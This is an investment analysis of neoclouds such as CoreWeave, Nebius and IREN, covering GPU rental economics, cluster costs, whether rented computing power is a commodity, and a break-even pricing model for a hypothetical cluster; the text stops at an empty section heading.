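# Neoclouds as investments: rented GPUs, borrowed money and what the capacity is worth when contracts end

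## What a neocloud is and how the money flows

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It buys the chips, mostly from the American designer Nvidia, and installs them in data centres that it usually leases. Its largest customers are AI laboratories such as OpenAI, which need computing power to build and run their models, and hyperscalers. The hyperscalers are the few very large cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) that own data centres but still need more computing power. CoreWeave, of Livingston, New Jersey, is the biggest neocloud that publishes full accounts. Two others with listed shares are Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and IREN, an Australian company that also mines bitcoin.

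The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, and they suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. A general cloud company sells almost every kind of computing service in every region. Neoclouds typically offer only a handful of GPU server types, according to the investment firm Activant Capital's *AI Infrastructure* (2026), and compete mainly on performance for the price.

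### Clusters, GPU-hours and megawatts

A single chip would take too long to train a large AI model, so engineers split the work across thousands of chips. Each chip processes a share of the data or holds a slice of the model. The chips then exchange results, update the model and start the next round, repeating this a huge number of times. In most training runs, every chip must finish a round before the next can begin, so one failing chip or slow cable can hold up all the others.

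For this reason customers rent whole clusters rather than loose chips. A cluster consists of chips in servers, servers in racks, a very fast network between the racks, and the storage, cooling and software that keep it running. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists network equipment that carries 800 gigabits a second, and software that looks for "stragglers", the chips that lag behind the rest. Running a finished model for its users, which the industry calls inference, needs less coordination. CoreWeave uses some smaller sites close to customers for inference and larger ones for training.

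Customers measure capacity in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, so a laboratory that reserves 1,000 chips for a day buys 24,000 GPU-hours. Operators and their investors also count megawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a site can hold. *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) puts the wait at more than two years for large transformers and three to five years for a high-voltage substation. A company without a grid connection therefore cannot enter the market quickly, even if it has the money.

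A hypothetical cluster, which this report calls the example cluster, shows how the two units relate. It costs $60,000 per chip to buy and install. The neocloud rents it out at $2.80 per GPU-hour for 95% of the year, or 8,322 hours, so each chip brings in about $23,300 a year. Activant Capital reports that modern racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, and a common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips. Including cooling and the rest of the building, 2 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable round estimate. One megawatt then powers 500 chips, which bring in about $11.7 million a year.

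Bajarin estimates CoreWeave's annual revenue at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt in operation. CoreWeave's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, annualized and divided by the power it had running, comes to a little less, about $9 million. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since a site can have power for a while before the chips are installed and customers start to pay. New contracts can be worth far more. Nebius signed deals in the same quarter worth over $25 million a year per megawatt, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), but it did so during a shortage.

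### Following one dollar

When someone pays a monthly subscription for an AI assistant, the money goes to the laboratory or hyperscaler that runs the assistant, and that company spends part of it on computing. Laboratories also spend their investors' money on computing. A laboratory may rent directly from a neocloud, or from a hyperscaler that has itself rented capacity from a neocloud. In the second case, the money passes through two clouds before it reaches the owner of the chips.

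In the example cluster, running costs come to $10,000 a year per chip. Out of each dollar of rent:

- about 17 cents go to the landlord of the data centre;
- about 26 cents go to the power company, staff, repairs and other running costs;
- about 57 cents remain to pay for the chips and to reward whoever financed them.

The chip maker and the server builders want their $60,000 up front, while the rent arrives over years. Neoclouds cover the gap mostly with loans, so lenders have first claim on much of the 57 cents and shareholders get what is left. Some customers also pay in advance, which works like a loan from the customer.

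A fast-growing neocloud can spend far more than it takes in. CoreWeave had $3.66 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) puts its cash spending on equipment that quarter at $9.44 billion, or about $2.58 for every dollar of revenue. Interest payments used another 23 cents of each dollar. Customers' advance payments added $2.1 billion to cash flow. Without them, the company's operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced, mainly because customers owed it more at the end of the quarter than at the start.

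CoreWeave is buying equipment for capacity that will earn revenue in later quarters, so the $2.58 does not mean that it loses money on each chip. The interest bill is a better measure of financial strain, because much of it is for equipment already in use. At $846 million, it was about four times the quarter's operating income of $207 million.

Nvidia sells the chips, owns shares in some of the companies that buy them, and has agreed to take CoreWeave capacity that other customers leave unused.

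### Owners of chips, landlords, and companies that do both

Financial writers use the word neocloud for businesses that have little in common beyond the kind of building they occupy. They differ in who owns the chips and who owns the powered site.

CoreWeave owns chips and rents most of its sites. Like Nebius, it also writes the software that runs its clusters. This position brings in the most revenue per megawatt and carries the most risk, because the owner of a chip bears the loss when a better one arrives.

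Core Scientific, Cipher Digital and TeraWulf are landlords and, strictly, not neoclouds, because they rent out space and power. All three started out as bitcoin miners, so they already controlled land and large grid connections when AI companies began looking for both. They now supply powered shells, which are buildings with electricity and usually cooling, where tenants install their own computers. Bajarin estimates that Core Scientific earns about $1.4 million a year per megawatt, roughly an eighth of the CoreWeave figure. But it has little exposure to ageing chips.

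IREN owns both its sites, including their power connections, and the GPUs in them. It rents out the GPUs with less software on top than CoreWeave provides. It pays no landlord, but it has to raise money for the buildings as well as the chips.

Bajarin suspects that the landlords may have the most durable business of the three, because they stay out of the cycle of replacing hardware. That is plausible, but a landlord still depends on its tenant's finances. Core Scientific's largest agreement, worth $10.2 billion over 12 years, is with CoreWeave, whose own customer contracts average about five years. If CoreWeave could not find new customers for the space, Core Scientific would have a problem too, even though it owns none of the chips.

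Some neoclouds also own data centres. CoreWeave has begun to build some of its own, partly to control costs, and Nebius uses both its own sites and rented space.

### From shortage to scale

The business took its present form during the chip shortage of 2022 and 2023. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, demand for Nvidia's best chips far exceeded supply. The rental price of an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, rose to $8 an hour or more, according to Activant Capital, and start-ups joined waiting lists at the big clouds. By late 2023, OpenAI alone was getting a large share of the newest chips at Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

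Nvidia gave the newcomers an early place in the queue for its GPUs. Activant Capital, an investor, thinks Nvidia wanted more buyers because dozens of smaller companies have less bargaining power than a handful of hyperscalers that design their own chips. This interpretation of Nvidia's motives is consistent with its later investments in the same companies.

In mid-2023 Microsoft, short of capacity itself, signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to rent from CoreWeave. The deal gave the young company a customer whose promise to pay would satisfy lenders. Microsoft later signed with Nebius and with Lambda, another GPU cloud, and its neocloud commitments passed $60 billion by the end of 2025. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

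CoreWeave's growth since then looks like this:

| Period | Revenue | Net loss | Active power at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $229 million | $594 million | about 70 MW |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | $863 million | about 360 MW |
| 2025 | $5.1 billion | $1.2 billion | over 850 MW |
| July to September 2026 | $3.66 billion | $709 million | over 1,700 MW |

In two years, CoreWeave's revenue rose about 22-fold and its active power about twelvefold. Its losses also grew, but far more slowly than revenue. The company now expects 2026 revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

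CoreWeave has contracted for much more power than it uses. In June 2026 it had about 3.7 gigawatts under contract and 1.5 gigawatts active, according to The Energy Mag. By the end of September it had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract and 1.7 in use. In November, CoreWeave raised its revenue and profit forecasts but kept its year-end target for active power at just over 1.85 gigawatts. The forecasts rose because of higher prices and a different mix of contracts, rather than extra sites.

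### Nebius, IREN and the rest

Nebius and IREN are smaller and at an earlier stage. The table sets their results for the quarter to September 2026 beside CoreWeave's.

| Company | Revenue | Net loss | Signed future revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $3.66 billion | $709 million | $132.5 billion |
| Nebius | $981 million | $37.5 million | $38.7 billion |
| IREN | $228 million | $263 million | $20.3 billion |

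The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Nebius's is its remaining performance obligations, a strictly defined accounting measure, while CoreWeave's is its revenue backlog, which includes more. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave reported a backlog of $66.8 billion, about a tenth more than its remaining performance obligations of $60.7 billion.

Nebius's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $981 million, almost seven times that of a year earlier, which brought its total for the first nine months to $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026). It spends more relative to revenue than CoreWeave does. In the third quarter it put $7.3 billion into equipment and other long-lived assets, more than seven dollars for each dollar of revenue, and it plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027. Meta, an important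 customer, signed a first agreement worth about $3 billion over five years (Nebius, 2025) and a later one that could be worth as much as $27 billion.

Nebius has also run into the most common problem in the business, late buildings. Some of the sites it rents, including later phases of a New Jersey project, have been delayed into the first half of 2027, and it now expects 2026 revenue at the bottom of its earlier range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion. It says the customer contracts tied to those sites remain in force.

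IREN is partway through a shift from bitcoin mining to AI cloud services. In a single quarter, its AI cloud revenue rose from $71 million to $200 million while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million (Telecompaper, *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*, 2026). Its backlog is $20.3 billion (EconoTimes, *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips*, 2026), about 22 times its revenue at the current annual rate. Contracts in this industry last years rather than decades, so most of the backlog has to be earned from capacity that IREN has yet to switch on. A $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft makes up almost half of the backlog, if none of that contract has yet turned into revenue.

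Lambda, Crusoe and Voltage Park are also in the business, and have raised large sums from venture investors and private lenders.

### The investor's question

The companies that own chips all spend heavily at the start, collect a fixed income for about five years, and then own used equipment. Nobody can know in advance how much that equipment will be able to earn.

The last stage matters because the first contract may not return enough by itself. In the example cluster, each chip earns about $13,300 a year after running costs, or $66,500 over five years. On the $60,000 spent at the outset, that is a return of roughly 3.5% a year. An investor who requires 10% would turn it down unless the chips kept earning after the first contract ended or sold for a good price second-hand.

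Past rental prices give reasons for both hope and fear about the value of older GPUs. An H100 rented for $8 an hour in 2023 and around $2 in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's managers told analysts that its older chips were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. They gave no price index to support this, and a shortage that raises the price of old chips can end. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in the month before it published those results (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), although its backlog had grown by more than a quarter since June.

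## Is rented computing power a commodity?

A commodity is a good that buyers choose on price, because one seller's version is as good as another's. A miller who needs wheat of a certain grade doesn't care which farm grew it. No farmer can charge more than the going rate, so a farm's profit depends on its costs and on whether wheat is scarce that year. If rented GPUs work the same way, the prices a neocloud charges during a shortage are a poor guide to what it will earn afterwards.

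### What the sellers have in common

Nearly all neoclouds buy the same Nvidia chips, and many connect them according to Nvidia's standard cluster plans, called reference designs. Customers ask for a chip by model, such as the H100 or the newer B200 and GB300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and each model has its own market price. Most clusters share out work among users with Slurm or Kubernetes, which are open source, so any rival can install them.

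New sellers also keep arriving. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks 323 GPU clouds, compared with 124 in the firm's first survey.

### Where clusters differ

The simplest difference is the delivery date. A laboratory racing to finish a model will pay more for chips available this month than for the same chips in six months. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that start-ups often have to accept distant start dates, or chips they would not have chosen. Neoclouds with capacity already running therefore have an advantage, but only until other sites open.

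Reliability matters most for the largest jobs, because a cluster of thousands of chips breaks down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unplanned interruptions stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *CoreWeave*. After a failure, the job usually goes back to its last saved copy, called a checkpoint, and repeats the work done since. Each failure therefore leaves every chip in the job idle or repeating work for the time it takes to notice the fault and restart, plus about half the interval between checkpoints.

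Suppose a job runs on 4,096 chips at $4 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. A good cloud notices a fault in 15 minutes and restarts the job on a spare machine in 10. With half an hour of repeated work, the failure wastes 55 minutes of computing time, worth about $15,000. A weaker cloud takes an hour to notice and 15 minutes to restart, so the same failure costs about $29,000. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) is the source of these response times, and it also assumes that weaker clouds have more failures.

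Networks vary even among clouds that follow the same Nvidia design. Amazon's cloud, AWS, uses its own network technology, and users told SemiAnalysis that several engineers could need weeks or months to make it perform as well as the usual alternatives. The best neoclouds also include support from engineers in the rental price, while AWS charges a support fee that starts at 10% of the bill and drops to 3% as spending rises.

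Security differs between providers, sometimes alarmingly. On clusters from FPT, a Vietnamese cloud, and Ori, a British one, network settings let SemiAnalysis' testers see every other customer's machines. When they simulated a hardware failure at Ori, no automatic alert appeared in 18 hours. CoreWeave's security is much stricter, though some expert users complain that its restrictions block their usual tools.

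To see what all this is worth, Nanos and colleagues added up a customer's costs over three years, including storage, support, engineers' time and work lost to failures. The table gives the totals relative to those at the best neoclouds.

| Use of the cluster | Price per GPU-hour | Best neoclouds | Second-tier neoclouds | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One huge training run, 5,184 chips | $4.00 at all three | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
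| Many small research jobs, 2,048 chips | Market prices | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Inference on single servers, 512 chips | Market prices | 1.00 | under 1.01 | 1.59 |

Inference on single servers is close to a commodity. If one server fails, software sends its requests to the others, so customers can use cheap capacity from almost any provider. For a huge training run, the best neoclouds could charge a good deal more than second-tier rivals and still cost the customer less overall. Some newer ways of running models spread the work across many servers, which would make reliability matter more for inference too.

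These figures come from a calculator whose inputs are partly judgments. Much of the gap between the two groups of neoclouds in the first row comes from assuming that second-tier clouds have a failure record about 60% worse. SemiAnalysis based its inputs on tests and customer interviews, and in April 2026 it was still asking customers for real failure records. The 15% is therefore a reasonable estimate from a well-informed firm, but nobody has measured it.

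### What the ratings measure

SemiAnalysis also publishes ClusterMAX, the best-known ratings of GPU clouds. Its staff run real workloads on each cloud, read the technical documents and security certificates, and interview customers. They then give the cloud a tier rather than a score, based on ten criteria: security, lifecycle, orchestration (the software that assigns work to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Ratings are relative, according to *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, so a cloud's rating can drop because its rivals improve, even if the cloud hasn't become worse.

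The September 2026 edition covered 77 clouds, and only 19 earned one of the four medals. CoreWeave and Nebius hold Platinum, the top tier, Google and Oracle hold Gold, and Microsoft's Azure, Lambda and three smaller clouds hold Silver. Another 15 received a "participation ribbon" for doing the bare minimum. More than half of the 77 were either below that level or impossible to test.

Clouds differ widely in quality, but their rankings change quickly. In November 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reported that CoreWeave was the only cloud that could consistently charge premium prices. Nebius joined it within a year. Crusoe was rated Gold in April 2026 but Bronze by September, after SemiAnalysis raised its standards.

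Investors should be careful with these ratings. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to companies that finance neoclouds, although it has said that what clients pay does not depend on the ratings. The ratings also partly reflect price. SemiAnalysis explained Nebius' promotion partly by Nebius' ability to charge more, so the Platinum tier can't independently show that quality explains the price.

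The ratings also cover only managed clusters, which the cloud sets up and runs for the customer. SemiAnalysis writes for founders who have millions or even billions of dollars to spend but no experience running a large fleet of chips. Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025, has its own engineers and cloud, so a high rating is weaker evidence of what such a customer would pay.

### How prices form

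Unlike wheat, GPU capacity mostly lacks a current public price. Buyers and sellers negotiate large rentals privately and rarely publish the rates, and no active market in futures or other derivatives provides a reference price.

Price indices fill some of the gap, but they measure different things. On October 16, 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour. That week the median advertised rate was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, while the median reflects rates advertised to any customer, so the 29% gap between them does not mean that one seller charges 29% more than another.

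The price of rented computing power depends heavily on the length of the contract. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues put the hourly price of a GB300 at $6.75 on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year contract. An owner who rents for one year at a time expects the price to fall each year as better chips arrive. If the one-year price fell by a fifth every year, it would average $4.15 over six years, slightly more than the six-year contract price. The difference would compensate the owner for the risk that prices fall faster.

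Announced contracts show a similar pattern, although companies usually disclose revenue and power rather than hourly rates. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) compares several of them:

| Contract | Customer's commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million (estimate by the bank HSBC) |
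| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million |
| Nvidia's contract with IREN | 5 years | $18.2 million to $18.7 million |
| Average at Nscale, a British neocloud | 5 years | $13.45 million |
| Microsoft's contract with IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million |

At the example cluster's 500 chips per megawatt, $40 million a year is roughly $9.60 per GPU-hour and $9.7 million is roughly $2.30. In the last rows, IREN earns almost twice as much per megawatt from Nvidia as from Microsoft, on contracts of the same length. The Nvidia figure looks somewhat higher because it counts only the power that reaches the computers. Microsoft also signed in November 2025, before prices rose, and the date of signing can matter more than the quality of the seller.

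The fair test of whether GPU capacity is a commodity is to compare what different sellers charge for the same chip, at the same time, for a similar commitment. Price differences between rental periods don't settle the question, because ordinary commodities also cost different amounts for different delivery periods. For clusters of 2,048 B200s in August 2025, Nanos and colleagues used $2.40 an hour at neoclouds and $3.10 at a hyperscaler. The hyperscaler's price included an assumed 75% discount, which implies a list price of about $12.40. Large customers don't pay list price, so comparisons that use it greatly overstate how much cheaper neoclouds are.

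The price range is narrower among neoclouds. Nanos and colleagues' review of CoreWeave for the 2025 ratings cites several cases in which the company charged 10% to 15% more per GPU-hour than direct rivals, including Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. That premium is about the same as the extra cost the calculator attributes to second-tier clouds.

### Whether software holds customers

A neocloud could avoid competing on price alone if its customers found it hard to leave. To move, a customer has to copy its data, set up user accounts and job queues, test the new cluster and tune its network. For the research cluster in the cost study, SemiAnalysis assumed 25 petabytes of fast storage. Copying that much over a 100-gigabit connection takes about 23 days, and some clouds charge for taking data out.

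The setup time needed to switch providers matters less on a long contract. A month spent setting up 5,184 chips, rented at $4 an hour each, costs about $15 million. Over a three-year contract, that adds less than 3% to the bill for the chips, so a rival offering the same quality for 5% less could win the customer when the current contract ended. On a three-month contract, setup would take up a third of the rental period, so customers on short contracts have more reason to stay.

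Neocloud software is easy to move between providers. CoreWeave's best-known program, SUNK, runs Slurm on Kubernetes, and CoreWeave has licensed it to customers for use on other companies' clusters. SemiAnalysis doesn't think the licences bring in meaningful revenue. CoreWeave's storage works with programs written for Amazon's widely copied storage system, so a customer can leave without rewriting them. Other neoclouds build on CoreWeave's published software packages, and FPT runs its clusters with a tool written by Nebius.

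CoreWeave also bought Weights & Biases, whose software AI researchers use to track their experiments. Researchers may grow attached to it, but many were using it on other clouds before the purchase. Leaving AWS is harder in one respect, because its tool for resuming a training run after a failure works only on AWS.

A customer stays with a neocloud for five years mainly because its contract obliges it to pay whether or not it uses the chips.

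### An advantage or a shortage

Prices have already been through one full cycle. According to Activant Capital, neoclouds charged more than the hyperscalers during the first shortage because they could deliver scarce chips quickly. By March 2025 the rental market had cooled (Patel, Chen and Nishball, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, 2025), and the hyperscalers had become the more expensive choice. When chips ran short again in 2026, some neoclouds asked one-year customers to pay up to 100% of the contract in advance. The neoclouds' engineering can't have changed enough in three years to explain these swings.

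The companies can reasonably reply that scarcity alone doesn't explain CoreWeave's premium over other neoclouds, which appeared in 2025, before the worst of the second shortage. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* (2025) credits the company's engineering and support and describes the ratings as a test of its judgment under pressure.

In the example cluster, a 10% price premium brings in another $2,330 a year per chip. Costs stay the same, so the return over the first five years rises from about 3.5% to 9.5%.

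Keeping that premium is harder. CoreWeave itself acknowledges that advances like its own improve the whole industry. Nebius' promotion and the reuse of CoreWeave's software suggest that good ideas spread within a year or two. A five-year contract locks in today's premium only for the chips it covers, so CoreWeave has to earn the premium again with each new generation of chips.

In a true commodity business the producer with the lowest costs does best, and for neoclouds the largest cost that varies between companies may be interest. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that sell the same Nvidia chips to the same customers, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. On $1 billion of debt the difference is $80 million a year. If lenders supplied three quarters of the $60,000 for each chip in the example cluster, the difference would be $3,600 per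 chip in the first year, slightly more than a 15% price premium brings in. A neocloud with excellent engineers can therefore earn less than an ordinary one that borrows at a lower rate.

By late November 2026 the shortage seemed to be easing. SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own AI data centres, cut its rental price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and Anthropic returned some capacity, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh expects new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to free more chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, also in The Information, cites brokers who say start-ups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers. Small sellers are cutting prices too. On December 3, 24 of the 82 offers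 on the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* were at least 20% below their median for the previous 90 days.

Most of these reports cover short rentals or small sellers, and rates on five-year contracts may move much less. If the surplus lasts, new contracts will show whether customers still pay CoreWeave and Nebius more than other neoclouds.

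## What a cluster costs and what it must earn

A price that suits the customer can still be too low for the owner, who has a limited number of years to earn back the cost of the cluster.

### The bill for one chip

The table breaks down the example cluster's $60,000 of capital and $10,000 of yearly running costs. The breakdown uses round, assumed figures, not any company's accounts.

| Cost | When the owner pays | Per chip | Per megawatt (500 chips) |
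|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | once | $48,000 | $24 million |
| Network between the racks | once | $6,000 | $3 million |
| Storage | once | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Installation, testing and spares | once | $4,000 | $2 million |
| **Total capital** | | **$60,000** | **$30 million** |
| Data-centre rent | every year | $4,000 | $2 million |
| Electricity | every year | $1,400 | $0.7 million |
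| Repairs | every year | $1,800 | $0.9 million |
| Staff and customer support | every year | $1,800 | $0.9 million |
| Insurance, tax and other | every year | $1,000 | $0.5 million |
| **Total running cost** | | **$10,000** | **$5 million** |

Electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost. Two kilowatts per GPU, running all year, comes to about 17,500 kilowatt-hours, or $1,400 at 8 cents each. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 17 cents to the cost of each rented GPU-hour.

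Rents give a rough idea of how much more capital a company needs if it owns its building, as IREN does. Burch and Margulies (2026) write in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* that lenders will finance a data centre over about 15 years. Over that time, at a 10% return, the example's rent of $2 million a year per megawatt would pay for a building that cost $15 million per megawatt. The $1.4 million that Core Scientific earns would pay for one that cost $11 million. Landlords also pay for upkeep and taxes out of the rent, so they can probably afford somewhat less. These building costs come to $21,000 to $30,000 per chip, well below the cost of the servers. Burch and Margulies also write that GPU servers cost more than the facilities that house them.

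CoreWeave's budget suggests that $30 million of equipment per megawatt is realistic. Dina reports that the company expects $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026 and a net increase of about 1,000 megawatts in use over the year. That is about $38 million for each new megawatt. Some of the money pays for CoreWeave's own buildings and for equipment that will start work in 2027, so the equipment for each megawatt probably costs less.

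### The break-even price

The owner needs a rental price that covers the running costs, returns the capital and pays a return on whatever capital is still outstanding. For a cluster that rents at the same price every year, that price is:

p = (C × CRF + F) / H

C is the capital cost, F the yearly running cost and H the number of rented hours in a year. CRF is the capital recovery factor, the level yearly payment that pays back one dollar with interest:

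CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required yearly return and n is the number of years. The calculation is the same as for a home mortgage with equal payments.

With a 10% return over five years, the CRF is 0.2638, so the example cluster has to earn $15,828 a year for its capital and $10,000 for its running costs. Over 8,322 rented hours, that comes to $3.10 an hour. In the first year, $6,000 of the $15,828 is the return on the money invested, and the other $9,828 reduces the amount outstanding.

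This assumes that the equipment is worth nothing after five years. If it still has value, the owner can subtract that value, discounted to today, from C before applying the formula. For example, if the owner recovers 20% of the cost, or $12,000, after five years, that amount is worth $7,451 today at a discount rate of 10% a year, and the break-even price falls to $2.87.

The example cluster's contract pays $2.80. To earn 10% at that price, the owner would need the equipment to be worth about $15,400 when the contract ends, or 26% of what it cost.

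| Change to the example | Break-even price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None (five years, 95% rented, 10% return, nothing left at the end) | $3.10 |
| Six years to recover the cost | $2.86 |
| Four years | $3.48 |
| Three years | $4.10 |
| 20% of the cost recovered after five years | $2.87 |
| 80% of hours rented | $3.69 |
| 7% required return | $2.96 |
| 15% required return | $3.35 |
| Equipment costs 10% more | $3.29 |
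| Running costs are 10% higher | $3.22 |

The break-even price depends most on how long the owner has to recover the cost. An owner with three years needs a dollar an hour more than one with five, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only 25 cents. Burch and Margulies put interest rates at 9% for established neoclouds and 11% or more for newcomers. If all their capital cost that much, a newcomer's break-even price would be about 10 cents higher than an established neocloud's. That difference is small, but buyers also expect newcomers to match or undercut CoreWeave's and Nebius' prices.

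A 10% price cut changes income by as much as a 10% premium does. At $2.52 an hour, the example cluster would bring in $54,900 per chip over five years after running costs, which is less than the $60,000 the owner spent. Empty hours also reduce income. At $2.80, the owner has to rent out the chips 90% of the time to recover the capital, with no return. At 80%, the shortfall is almost $12,000 per chip.

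An hour counts as rented here if a customer is paying for it. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for the capacity it reserved even if it doesn't use it. The owner loses rented hours when equipment fails, a site opens late, or one contract ends before the next begins.

Microsoft's contract with IREN, which brings in about $9.7 million a year per megawatt, shows how small the return can be. If IREN's costs matched the example's, it would spend $3 million of that on running costs, since it pays no rent, and have $6.7 million left to pay for $30 million of equipment. That is a return of just under 4% a year over five years, before counting the cost of the building. IREN's actual costs may be lower. If they are not, the contract is a good investment only if the chips and the site continue to earn substantial income after it ends.

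### How the example compares with published estimates

Renting out servers with little extra software leaves a gross margin of 55% to 65% before depreciation, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*. Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. The example cluster's margin is 57%, within that range.

McKinsey also cites "some reports" that GPU rental businesses have a gross margin of 14% to 16% after labour, power and depreciation, lower than that of many ordinary retailers. The example cluster has a margin of 14% if its owner spreads the $60,000 over six years, but less than 6% over five. Choosing six years rather than five therefore accounts for more than half of the 14% margin, although it has no effect on cash.

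The comparison with retailers is too favorable to neoclouds. A shop may sell its stock many times a year, so a thin margin can produce a good return on the money invested in it. At a 14% margin, the example cluster earns about $3,300 a year before interest on $60,000 of equipment.

McKinsey warns that "returns will flatline" if utilisation slips below 80% or rental prices fall slightly. The formula gives almost the same threshold at the break-even price of $3.10 an hour, where the example's return over five years reaches zero when 81% of the hours are rented. The threshold falls as the price rises, so the 80% warning applies to contracts with thin margins. At $4 an hour, the owner would still recover its capital with 63% of the hours rented.

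SemiAnalysis' estimates look much better because they use prices from the 2026 shortage. In July, Nishball and colleagues modelled a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips that a neocloud rents out for one year at a time, starting at $6.75 an hour, and calculated a return of 40.7% a year. With a backstop, the return dropped to 25.4%, because Nvidia takes part of the revenue in exchange for promising to rent the capacity at a set price if no one else does.

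The example cluster earns an even higher return at these prices, about 50% a year over six years if the hourly rate starts at $6.75 and falls by a fifth every year. SemiAnalysis probably assumed higher costs, more empty hours or a faster drop in prices.

The two calculations agree more closely at the bottom of the range. SemiAnalysis modelled a neocloud that finds no other customers and rents everything to Nvidia, at an illustrative average of $2.36 an hour over six years. It broke even or lost a little. The example cluster loses about 1% a year at that price. A cost of $60,000 per chip therefore seems realistic, and the wide range of returns comes mainly from the rental price.

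| Price per GPU-hour | Contract | Example cluster's yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| $2.36 | six years | about −1% |
| $2.80 | five years | 3.5% |
| $3.10 | five years | 10% |
| $4.00 | five years | 27% |
| $6.75, falling by a fifth each year | one year at a time | about 50% |

All of these returns assume that the equipment is worth nothing at the end. No owner has locked in the last return, because someone who rents out the equipment a year at a time knows the price for only the first year and has to forecast the other five. Rental prices were already falling by late November 2026.

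A very high percentage return can also come with a modest profit in dollars. Nishball and colleagues point out that if customers' advance payments cover the whole cost of a cluster, the owner invests nothing and its return is infinite in theory.

SemiAnalysis also published a pre-tax margin, which deducts interest. It is 14.8% when the neocloud finances the cluster at 5.62%, and 5.4% at 10%. The 14.8% is close to the margin McKinsey cites, but this is a coincidence because McKinsey's figure excludes interest.

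### Spending ahead of revenue

The gap between spending and earning is wider for a whole company than for one cluster. CoreWeave's planned capital spending for 2026 is nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. Those figures would mean serious trouble for a mature company, but at the example cluster's ratio of revenue to spending, $38 billion of equipment would bring in about $14.8 billion a year once fully rented, which is more than CoreWeave's total expected revenue for 2026.

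CoreWeave's 2025 forecasts show how loosely one year's spending is connected to the same year's revenue. That November, the company said an outside developer was behind schedule on a data centre. It cut its capital spending forecast from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, according to Fortune (2025), but its revenue forecast fell by only about 3%. The customer accepted a later schedule and kept the full value of its contract, and CoreWeave told analysts spending would rise sharply in 2026.

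The same timing affects quarterly figures. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported $14.5 billion of capital spending, more than the $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion it had forecast, because it brought deliveries forward. It paid only $9.4 billion in cash for equipment. Much of the difference is presumably equipment it had received but would pay for in later quarters.

CoreWeave's free cash flow, the cash from operations minus the cash spent on equipment, was negative by $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $5.7 billion in the second and $7.5 billion in the third, according to Global Data Center Hub. Even after counting customers' advance payments, the company had to raise almost $18 billion from lenders and shareholders or draw it from its cash reserves over those nine months.

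In its annual report for 2025, CoreWeave set a goal of more than 8 gigawatts of active power by 2030, over four times what it expects to have at the end of 2026. At $30 million per megawatt, adding roughly 6 gigawatts would take about $185 billion of equipment, not counting replacements for chips that wear out or become obsolete before then.

### Why growth depresses profit

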